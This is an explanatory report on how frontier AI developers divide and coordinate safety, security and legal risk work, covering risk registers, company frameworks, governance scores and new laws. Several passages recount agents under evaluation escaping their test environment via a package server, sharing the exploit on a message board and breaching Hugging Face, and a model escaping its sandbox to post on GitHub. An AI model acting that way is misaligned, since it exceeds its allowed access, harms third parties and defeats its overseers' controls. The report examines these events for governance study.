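# Organising safety, security and legal risk work at AI developers: separate or integrated risk registers

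## The three functions and the risk register

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, face several kinds of risk from the same product. A user might get a model to help with a cyberattack, an intruder might copy the model, and a court or regulator might hold the company liable for either. Developers divide the management of these risks among safety teams, security teams, and legal and compliance teams. Each group may keep its own list of risks, called a risk register, with its own scales, deadlines and chain of command. The alternative is to rank all the risks on one list. Whether that would help depends on how the teams' work differs, what a register contains, and what people mean by "integrated" risk work.

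### What each function protects

The safety function consists of the teams that assess and reduce the harm a model could do, either because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. It mostly protects people outside the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for safety standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Safety teams rely mainly on model evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as find and exploit a software flaw, or what it tends to do unprompted. Staff can plan much of this work in advance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should do most of their risk management before the final training run, then repeat the tests during training and after release. The deadline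 is therefore usually a training milestone or release date.

The security function protects the company's systems, data and model weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The threats are intruders, insiders and, more recently, the company's own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating software. Security staff work from monitoring alerts, access logs and intrusion tests, in which testers try to break in with the company's permission. They often have only minutes or hours to respond, and the person on call may have to decide with very little information.

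The legal and compliance function interprets the company's legal duties, checks that the company meets them and handles reports to authorities. It protects the company against penalties and lawsuits and, less directly, the people the laws are meant to protect. Its evidence is statutes, contracts, claims and documents showing who knew what and when, and outsiders set its deadlines. A guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), notes that securities rules may require a company to determine whether a cybersecurity incident is material, meaning roughly that investors ought to know about it. Lawyers have to decide this using facts that the security team holds and may still be collecting.

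The division between safety and security used to look fairly clear. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) separated techniques for attacking a model from techniques for using a model to attack others, which is close to how security and safety teams divide their work. But they also listed matters that cut across the two, such as governance and insider security. An AI agent that gets out of its test environment fits this division badly, because it is both the model that the safety function studies and an intruder that the security function has to stop. Campos and colleagues class containment as largely information security, but they include containing an agentic model.

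### What a risk register contains

A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with a description, an estimate of likelihood and harm, an owner, the measures taken and their status. Quinn and colleagues give a template for cybersecurity, and Campos and colleagues propose one for AI developers that adds two kinds of indicator. The table combines the two templates, and its example entry and all its figures are invented.

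| Field | What staff write there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A reference number | 14 |
| Description | A scenario: source, weakness, what it affects, result | During a hacking evaluation, an AI agent exploits a flaw in an internal server, reaches the internet and breaks into another company's systems |
| Category | A grouping that lets staff compare similar risks | Containment of AI agents |
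| Likelihood | The chance of the event over a fixed period, given present measures | 25% a year |
| Impact | The harm if it happens | $40 million |
| Exposure | Likelihood multiplied by impact | $10 million a year |
| Priority | Rank on the list | 2 |
| Response | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid, with details | Mitigate: cut the server off from the internet; halt any run that contacts an unapproved address |
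| Response cost | Estimated cost of the measures | $600,000 |
| Risk indicator | A measurable sign that the risk is growing | Unapproved network requests per 1,000 runs |
| Control indicator | A measurable sign that the measures work | Share of staged escape attempts that the environment blocks |
| Owner | The person answerable for the risk | Head of evaluation infrastructure, by name |
| Status | Present state and next step | Open; server change due in three weeks |

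A usable risk description sets out a cause and a consequence, for instance a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages particular servers and costs the company revenue. Quinn and colleagues complain that people write entries like "I'm worried about floods", which nobody can analyse.

When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching level, or work stops until it does. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example: once a model solves 60% of Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that nobody can yet establish such links between capability and risk with much confidence.

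According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that a system is safe, the risk owner either accepts the remaining risk or commits more resources to it. Developers do not always name a risk owner. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave NVIDIA half marks on this point because NVIDIA promises clear roles and responsibilities in its framework but does not identify risk owners.

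### Scores before and after measures

A single risk can have several scores, and confusing them can easily distort a ranking. Inherent risk is the risk with no measures in place. Current risk is the risk with existing measures in place. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the planned response. Some organisations also record a target, which is the residual risk they would accept.

If the invented entry had a 60% yearly chance of escape with no containment, its inherent exposure would be $24 million (0.6 × $40 million). Present measures reduce that to $10 million. If the planned response cuts the chance to 5% and halves the damage by catching the agent sooner, the residual exposure is $1 million. The entry might therefore be at the top of a list sorted by inherent risk but near the bottom of one sorted by residual risk. Either method is valid, but if the security team reports residual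 scores and the safety team reports inherent ones, a combined ranking is meaningless.

The term "inherent risk" is confusing because Quinn and colleagues define it as the risk without any intervention, but from the second review onwards their template also uses it for the assessment made before the next response. A residual risk score is only a forecast until someone has installed and tested the measures.

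Another problem with dollar figures is that they tend to count harm to outsiders only as far as the company expects to pay for it. A safety team using the Guide 51 definition would score the same escape by the people it could hurt. Putting these scores on one scale is a separate and difficult problem.

### Separate, federated and integrated registers

With separate registers, often called silos, each function keeps and ranks its own list, and the company has no common ranking. With an integrated register, staff score the risks of all functions on common scales and rank them together in one list. With federated registers, each function keeps a working list and passes its most serious entries, rescored on common scales, to a company-wide list.

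Quinn and colleagues recommend a process close to the federated arrangement. Risk officers group similar entries from lower-level registers, make the definitions and values consistent, judge which entries matter at their own level and decide which to send further up. The same risk can rank differently on the cybersecurity list and the company's. A companion report from NIST, IR 8286C, covers this process for cybersecurity registers in more detail.

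An incident in the summer of 2026 shows the difference. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating found ways out of their test environment, and in July they breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reports that the agents got internet access by exploiting Artifactory, a server for downloading software packages, and shared the method on an improvised message board. Their activity had caused an outage by July 4. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, and its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the server.

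How might a company record such an event? (What follows is hypothetical and does not describe OpenAI's own records.)

Under separate registers, the security team enters a compromised server and closes the entry once the server is clean. The safety team enters the finding that agents pass exploits to each other and schedules further study before release. The legal team enters nothing until somebody mentions that the agents reached a third party, which raises a possible claim and perhaps a duty to notify. The result is up to three entries on three different scales, and there may be nobody who sees that they describe the same event. The event may also not be entered at all, because two teams can each wrongly assume that the other is taking care of a risk, as Schuett (2022) points out in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*.

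Under federated registers, the working entries look the same, but the serious ones go to a central risk officer, who rescores them and can merge them into a single company-level risk. This works only if the functions send those entries to the officer. A security team that has rebuilt the server may consider the matter closed and send nothing.

An integrated register records an event in one entry with one owner. Security staff add the logs, safety staff add the evaluation results, and lawyers add the possible liabilities. The score has to reflect all three. The company can then see the whole event in one place, but someone has to weigh different kinds of harm against each other, and more people can read material that the lawyers or the security team might prefer to restrict.

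### Enterprise risk management and the three lines model

Enterprise risk management (ERM) means managing all of an organisation's risks together, under common rules and senior oversight. Leaders first set a risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk they will take in pursuit of their goals, along with narrower tolerances that staff can measure. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, the appetite is that email should work for the large majority of the day, and the tolerance is no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. Units then manage their own risks within these limits and report upwards, and senior managers use the combined reports to allocate money and assign owners. Campos and colleagues would put a chief risk officer in charge of the process but would not let that officer own individual risks, since people who advise on a decision should not also make it. A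 common register is one tool of ERM, and a company could maintain one without doing the rest.

The three lines model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), divides risk work into three kinds of role. People in first-line roles deliver the product and manage the risks that come with it. People in second-line roles supply expertise, monitor the first line and challenge it. Internal auditors form the third line, which checks the other two and answers to the board, independently of management. In an AI company, Schuett would count research leads and product managers as first line. Legal and compliance staff are second line if they only advise and first line if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. Security work can also fall in either line. Running the network's defences is first-line work, while reviewing another team's defences is second-line work. People disagree about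 how separate the lines should be.

### Ranking and action

Any of these arrangements can be tested on whether it ranks risks more accurately by expected harm and whether it leads people to stop a run, fix a server or fund a control in time. An observer can judge the ranking by comparing it with later losses or independent experts' estimates, and can judge action by counting how many measures staff finished and how long each took.

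Quinn and colleagues also treat these as separate steps, with prioritisation fourth in their cycle and the response fifth, and a company can succeed at either and fail at the other. The OpenAI case shows that information does not always lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents that were using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Another internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier. A common register might have put the two observations side by side, but someone would still have needed the authority and the willingness to halt the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which OpenAI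 did pause a pre-release model, after it escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Two cases are not enough to establish why OpenAI paused the model but let the evaluation continue.

### One list, one team, one boss

People who call for "integration" may want a shared list of risks, a shared team or a shared reporting line. The list determines which risks the company compares with each other, and the team determines who works together from day to day. The reporting line determines who settles disputes, for example when the safety team wants to halt a run that the security team considers contained.

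A company can have any of these without the others. Safety and security staff in different departments, under different executives, can score their risks on one register. A single team can investigate agent escapes together but log the results in two systems that nobody reconciles. The heads of safety and security can report to the same executive and never compare their lists of risks.

The IIA's text allows all of this. It defines the lines as roles, not structural elements. Management may blend or separate first- and second-line roles, and a company may have as many reporting lines to the board as it needs. *New lines*, the Chartered IIA's commentary on the model, adds that worries about whether someone has "crossed" or "blurred" a line have too often been used to justify reinforcing silos. So evidence that a common register helped a company is not evidence for moving its security staff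 under the head of safety. Putting both teams under one executive may also leave their registers separate.

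## How frontier AI developers divide responsibility

Most of what outsiders know about the risk registers, teams and reporting lines inside AI companies comes from frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and manage severe risks from their models. Twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. A reader can usually learn from a framework how the company tests a model, and sometimes who advises on the results, who makes the decision and who can overrule it. It is much harder to find out how safety, security and legal staff work together.

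### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a voluntary document on the most severe risks from new AI capabilities, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers what laws in California and the European Union require. When it announced the latter in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

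The main advisory body under both frameworks is the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of company leaders. It works from two internal documents. The Capabilities Report covers what a model can do in the three areas OpenAI tracks most closely: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Safeguards Report describes the ways severe harm could arise in a planned deployment, the safeguards and security controls against each, how well those work, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or different conditions.

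Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate, not the group, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership may also decide without the group, so the group cannot "filibuster". The leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who has the last word within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different one.

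OpenAI's framework formally separates advice, decision and oversight. Under the three lines model, the group is a second-line body, but its members are appointed by the people they are supposed to challenge. How much this matters depends on facts that are not in the framework, such as how often the leadership has rejected the group's advice and whether the board has ever intervened.

These decision rights also mostly concern deployments. If a severe risk develops quickly, the group can fast-track a report, and its chair is supposed to coordinate an immediate response with leadership. That may be fast enough for a surprising test result a week before launch, but it is less obviously useful to an on-call engineer who has to decide within the hour whether to stop an evaluation. OpenAI does not mention such an engineer in its description of who decides what.

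OpenAI's capability thresholds require both safety and security work. A model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity needs strong security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a stricter standard. In September 2026 the company designated Astra as its first model at this level, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. A decision to continue with such a model depends on the work of both functions, so a shared ranking of the remaining weaknesses would help whoever makes it.

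### Where OpenAI's safety, security and legal staff meet

In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI names six officers and bodies that may propose changes to the document, besides executive leadership:

- the Safety Advisory Group
- the Head of Safety Systems
- the Head of Preparedness
- the Chief Information Security Officer
- the Chief Compliance Officer
- the General Counsel

All three functions are on this list, but it only gives the six the right to propose changes to a policy document. OpenAI does not describe any meeting at which they compare risks. Its account of how the Safety Advisory Group works also does not list the group's members, so a reader can't tell whether the security chief or the General Counsel sits on the group or only sends it information.

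An earlier, beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* described the workflow more explicitly. It made a Preparedness team responsible for coordinating with other teams, collating their recommendations and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group. The teams it gave as examples included Safety Systems, Security and Policy Research, but not Legal. The Preparedness team's role is close to that of the central officer in a federated arrangement, at least for risks from a model's capabilities.

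Different groups at OpenAI manage its two current frameworks. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation to the leadership. The legal function runs the process for the *Frontier Governance Framework* and determines which updates it needs. Material changes then go to the Safety and Security Committee, which now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the company responsible for compliance with the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also promises continuing legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk functions follow the *Frontier Governance Framework*. These second-line reviews give the lawyers a reason to examine the safety and security teams' work, but only for compliance with that framework.

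The two frameworks also differ in what counts as a serious risk. Under the voluntary framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework's threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The legal framework also includes harmful manipulation, whereas OpenAI removed persuasion from the voluntary framework in 2025 and now handles it through other policies. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the top two legal tiers closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the voluntary framework, so staff could match those entries easily. Loss of control is harder to match because the legal tiers describe autonomy and deception, while the voluntary framework tracks self-improvement.

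The job titles may already be out of date. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness to lead the technical strategy and execution of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). In August 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quoted Amelia Glaese as vice president of research and safety, a post that is not among the six.

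### OpenAI's two incident plans

The division between safety and security is clearest in how OpenAI plans for incidents. In May 2026 OpenAI described an AI Safety Incident Response Plan in some detail. Staff may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, a colleague, a user, a regulator, the press, or a review of activity on or off the company's platform. They then:

1. decide whether the event counts as an AI safety incident, rate its severity and notify internal teams;
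2. contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact;
3. work on longer-term fixes, with a retrospective if they think one is needed;
4. check whether the law requires a report and, if so, gather the information for the authorities.

OpenAI also has a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. It has published only one sentence about the plan, stating that it may cover certain cybersecurity incidents the company has to report.

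OpenAI did not explain which plan applies to an event that fits both, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. The safety plan applies because OpenAI's definition of loss of control includes a model that evades its developer's controls. The cybersecurity plan seems to apply as well, because OpenAI's chapter on security covers the isolation of running models, with restricted internet access by default, under insider threats, alongside employee screening.

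The escape could therefore end up with two cases or none, just as it could under separate registers. The only link OpenAI describes is the duty to notify "appropriate internal teams" once staff have rated the severity. The full plans may well be more specific, since companies rarely publish such procedures in detail. OpenAI writes that it chose the definitions in its safety plan to suit operational decisions, which is sensible for people working under pressure. But this adds a third set of definitions to those in the two frameworks, and somebody has to translate between them before the company can compare an incident with the risks it had already recorded.

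OpenAI has since added a procedure for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, in which employees flag possible cases to safety and alignment teams, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

### Anthropic's officer, trust and Risk Reports

Anthropic has relied more on a single officer. An earlier edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to maintaining the position of Responsible Scaling Officer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in which researchers at SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks, describes the role under version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. The officer approved relevant training and deployment decisions and oversaw how the company carried out the policy, including whether the work had enough resources. Reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards went to the officer and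 the chief executive, who shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. The board approved changes to the policy, and Anthropic consulted the trust about them.

Anthropic had no standing advisory committee like OpenAI's, although it said it would ask for feedback on the two executives' conclusions. The SaferAI researchers could not tell whether the officer belonged to the first line or the second. The distinction matters because someone who approves releases and also oversees compliance with the release rules is partly checking their own work. Anthropic provided some protection against this by letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer and promising a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct.

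The current policy is version 3.4, in force since July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes its governance commitments as similar to those in the previous policy, but the trust has gained some powers. Since version 3.2, from April 2026, the trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the reviewers and brief it regularly. These powers make it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer and are the part of Anthropic's arrangement that most resembles a third line.

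Version 3 introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm, and its protective measures fit together, and assesses the overall level of risk. The reports must also cover whether the benefits of training or deploying the models justify the risks. Anthropic publishes them with some redactions.

The policy sorts risks by the harm that could result, not by the team that deals with them. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong case that neither use of its products nor theft of its model weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely. Product use is a problem for the safety function, and weight theft is one for the security function. An assessor who follows this approach has to consider both before reaching a conclusion, and can see when spending money on one would do little because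 the other has not been addressed.

Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals for security, alignment (making models behave as intended), safeguards and policy. It says it will publicly grade its own progress, but stresses that the goals are not hard commitments. One planned measure would combine safety and security evidence. Anthropic wants to collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (including its own AI systems), and training that departs from the principles it has published for its models. Staff with access to the logs could notice that a safety finding and a security alert concern the same event, even if the safety and security teams kept separate registers.

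The legal function is largely absent from this arrangement. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important, deliberately avoids the definitions in statutes such as California's, and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. A Risk Report might therefore summarise catastrophic risk well but omit a lawsuit or a missed reporting deadline.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports and the Roadmap as a gain in transparency, but points out that both still rely largely on self-reporting. External review helps, although a reviewer can more easily check the reasoning in a report than discover a risk that nobody wrote down.

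### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA

SaferAI's assessment gives a rougher picture of the other developers, based on their frameworks as they stood in 2025. Google DeepMind had a protocol for deciding whether to develop or deploy a model, but its framework referred only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" that review changes to it. SaferAI could not tell whether these bodies advise or oversee, and found no executive risk officer or management risk committee in the document. Google DeepMind was more specific about security. For each capability threshold, it recommended a level of protection on a scale from the research institute RAND and gave its reasons. It gave much less detail about who would judge whether that protection was adequate.

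Microsoft did best on risk ownership because it delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives. It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, though it does not clearly describe the officer's duties. The company's independent internal audit covers its framework.

Meta mentioned a particular leadership team and said leaders from several disciplines take part. It promised to stop development if its measures fail, but only for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

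xAI described its responses to incidents in some detail while keeping discretion at every step. Its account of who decides on a release was vague.

NVIDIA has risk management teams with the authority and expertise to intervene, though it did not specify their roles. It also promised regular safety drills, which OpenAI had explicitly deprioritised in 2025 in favour of continuously testing its safeguards.

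Two companies outside this group described arrangements that come closer to bringing all three functions together. G42, an Emirati technology company, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. At Amazon, when a model exceeds a critical capability threshold, the team that ran the evaluation sends its report to the senior vice president in charge of the model's development, the Chief Security Officer and legal counsel. Three departments therefore learn of the same result at the same time, but Amazon does not describe what they do next.

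In the table, "not in framework" means that SaferAI gave the company 0% for an executive risk officer or a management risk committee, the score it gives when a framework does not mention the item. Where the table has a dash, the company may have published the answer elsewhere.

| Developer | Safety lead | Security lead | Legal or compliance lead | Where they meet | Final decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
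| OpenAI | Head of Safety Systems; Head of Preparedness | Chief Information Security Officer | General Counsel; Chief Compliance Officer | Safety Advisory Group, whose exact membership is unclear | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | — | — | No standing committee in version 2.2 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) |
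| Google DeepMind | Not in framework | — | — | Not in framework, apart from unnamed governance bodies | — |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer | — | — | Not in framework | Senior executives with delegated authority |
| Meta | Not in framework | — | — | A leadership team | — |
| xAI | Not in framework | — | — | Not in framework | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | Not in framework | — | — | Risk management teams with unspecified roles | — |
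| G42 | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Head of Technology Risk (nearest equivalent) | General Counsel | Frontier AI Governance Board | — |
| Amazon | Not in framework | Chief Security Officer | Legal counsel | Shared evaluation report | — |

### How the twelve frameworks scored

The SaferAI researchers used 65 criteria in four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. They took the criteria from the proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher first scored the governance criteria and another scored the rest, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency.

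Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that adopted the best commitment made by any of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%. This was the largest such gap in the four groups. Most companies could therefore improve their governance by adopting written commitments that others in the industry have already made.

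The table gives the scores that bear most directly on coordination. Where the researchers reported only an upper limit, so does the table.

| Developer | Governance overall | Central risk function | Management risk committee | Executive risk officer | Challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 49% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
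| Google DeepMind | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 10% or less | 50% |
| Meta | 15% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% or less | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 38% | 0% | 90% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

SaferAI concluded that none of the twelve companies had established a central risk function, meaning a team that coordinates all of a company's AI risk processes. NVIDIA got half marks for its risk management teams, and nine companies got none. Without such a central team, a federated or integrated register would probably fall out of date fairly quickly.

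Risk committees were almost as rare, and only G42 had a formal one at management level (Amazon's score appears as 10% in one part of the study and 0% in another). Seven companies scored 10% or less on having someone who can challenge management's decisions, and seven scored 0% on internal audit.

The researchers scored only what the frameworks contain, so a low score may mean that a framework leaves out something the company does. Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA all scored 0% on internal audit, though companies of that size ordinarily employ internal auditors. The score shows only that they did not commit those auditors to AI risk in their frameworks. Scores also depend on how the researchers classified each body. OpenAI scored 0% for a management risk committee and 90% for an advisory committee because its Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and does not decide. Someone who saw only the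 first score might think that OpenAI's leaders had nowhere to discuss risks together.

Errors in the other direction are also possible, because a company can break a promise. The researchers cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document on a model's properties and test results) despite committing to share evaluation results. They also scored only whether a commitment exists, not whether the process behind it works.

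Rankings depend on what evidence a rater counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. The SaferAI researchers attribute the difference to the fact that they count only written commitments, while other raters also count safety research and model cards. They also have some stake in the results. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, and Campos and Papadatos worked on both the assessment and the proposal it uses as its standard. The researchers disclose the first of these connections, and they publish their reasoning for every score so that others can check it.

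The two leaders' scores are also out of date, because Anthropic has replaced the policy that SaferAI assessed and OpenAI has since published a framework that names its security, compliance and legal chiefs. Readers cannot measure progress against SaferAI's first round in 2024, because that round covered all public documents and not just frameworks. On balance, the assessment is good evidence that developers had made few public commitments to coordinate risk work across functions, but readers can infer little from it about how developers coordinate that work in private.

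### What stands in for a common register

None of these published arrangements is a register covering safety, security and legal risk. OpenAI does not mention one in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it does not publish the estimates. The SaferAI researchers likewise found no company that published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Companies could have such registers and would have good reason to keep them private, since a ranked list of unfixed weaknesses would help attackers and opposing lawyers.

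NVIDIA has described the system closest to an integrated risk register. It keeps a repository of potential hazards linked to the assets they could affect, and it scores risk as likelihood times severity times observability. The system therefore has two of the main parts of a register, a maintained list and a common formula. But the researchers could not see how NVIDIA connected the formula to particular scenarios, and their account does not suggest that the repository covers legal risk. Including observability also makes the scores hard to compare with ordinary expected losses. One risk could score twice as high as another because it is twice as bad or because the two differ in how easily staff can observe them.

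Other developers use documents that serve some of the purposes of a risk register. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. It can rest on the claim that the model cannot cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Among the frameworks SaferAI scored, Google DeepMind's provided some of the more detailed material for such arguments. Anthropic produces Risk Reports, and OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report on its risk assessment and protective measures for models covered by the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI publishes details in a system card or similar document at launch.

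Each of these can bring safety and security evidence together. A safety case has an advantage over a register because it must include an argument that the measures are sufficient, whereas a register entry can be marked "mitigated" without one. But a safety case is meant to establish whether a particular system is acceptable, and managers also need a register to decide which problems to fix first. Even with ten sound safety cases, a manager would not know whether to assign the next three engineers to the package server or to the misuse classifier.

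Model-by-model documents also cover some risks poorly. A flaw in a server that many evaluations share is not specific to one model, so it might appear in several reports or in none. OpenAI applies its legal framework to models it has deployed externally, but only in some cases to models it uses internally, so an unreleased model in a test environment may have no Model Report. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader, because the company uses them to assess the overall level of risk from its models.

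The timing also differs. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, and it can skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A serious incident can trigger an earlier update, but only for models covered by the EU's AI Act, and only if OpenAI has reason to think the incident has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. A security team that finds a new route out of a test environment needs an owner and a deadline for the problem by the next day, so it would have to record those in its own working list.

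## How legal duties and legal privilege shape the work

Laws require developers to write some of these documents. The same laws set deadlines for reporting incidents, which a company can meet only if its safety, security and legal staff combine what they know within days. But lawyers often want to keep written findings from most of their colleagues, because an opponent in court may later obtain those findings.

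### What the law requires of a company's organisation

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

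In the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories commit to assigning four kinds of responsibility:

- oversight of the way the company assesses and reduces risk, for example by a risk or audit committee of the board
- ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents, by executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research
- support and monitoring by at least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities
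- assurance that the arrangements are adequate, for example from the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate

The last three correspond closely to the three lines model, with a board committee above them. A company may divide the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure. Signatories must also give the people responsible adequate resources, including access to information. The Code does not specify where the security chief or the General Counsel fits in, or require a common register.

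California's law is less specific about roles. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework on ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of using their models internally. Another topic is the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of the framework. The company chooses those practices, but it must follow its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

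SB 53 also requires large developers to let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report serious dangers anonymously. Safety and security staff should both qualify. The company must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. Quarterly reporting is far too slow for an agent that is already escaping, but it could bring a neglected risk to the attention of people who can fund a fix.

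New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and a version rewritten in 2026 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Fisher Phillips reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will register developers, issue regulations and publish annual reports. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions closely match those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

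The main new requirement in the Illinois law is an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins (2026) report that this requirement starts on January 1, 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the provisions on frameworks also take effect on the later date.

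The Illinois audit fills a gap in California's SB 53, which has requirements and penalties but relies heavily on what companies tell the state. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US compliance regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They concluded that such regimes need capable institutions, security requirements, compliance checks and enforcement, and work less well when any of these is weak. An auditor in Illinois will have to test safety and security claims against the same framework, so someone at the company will probably have to gather evidence from both functions. No one can yet tell how well that will work.

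The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI on September 29, 2026, is a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company agrees to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack into systems;
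2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls;
4. designate an independent board committee to receive reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The controls in the Accord's first item include both safety and security work, and reports on them go to the same board committee, which would be a natural reader for an integrated register. But the Accord has no penalties or reporting deadlines, and its four items do not mention legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a light approach that the president called "self-policing".

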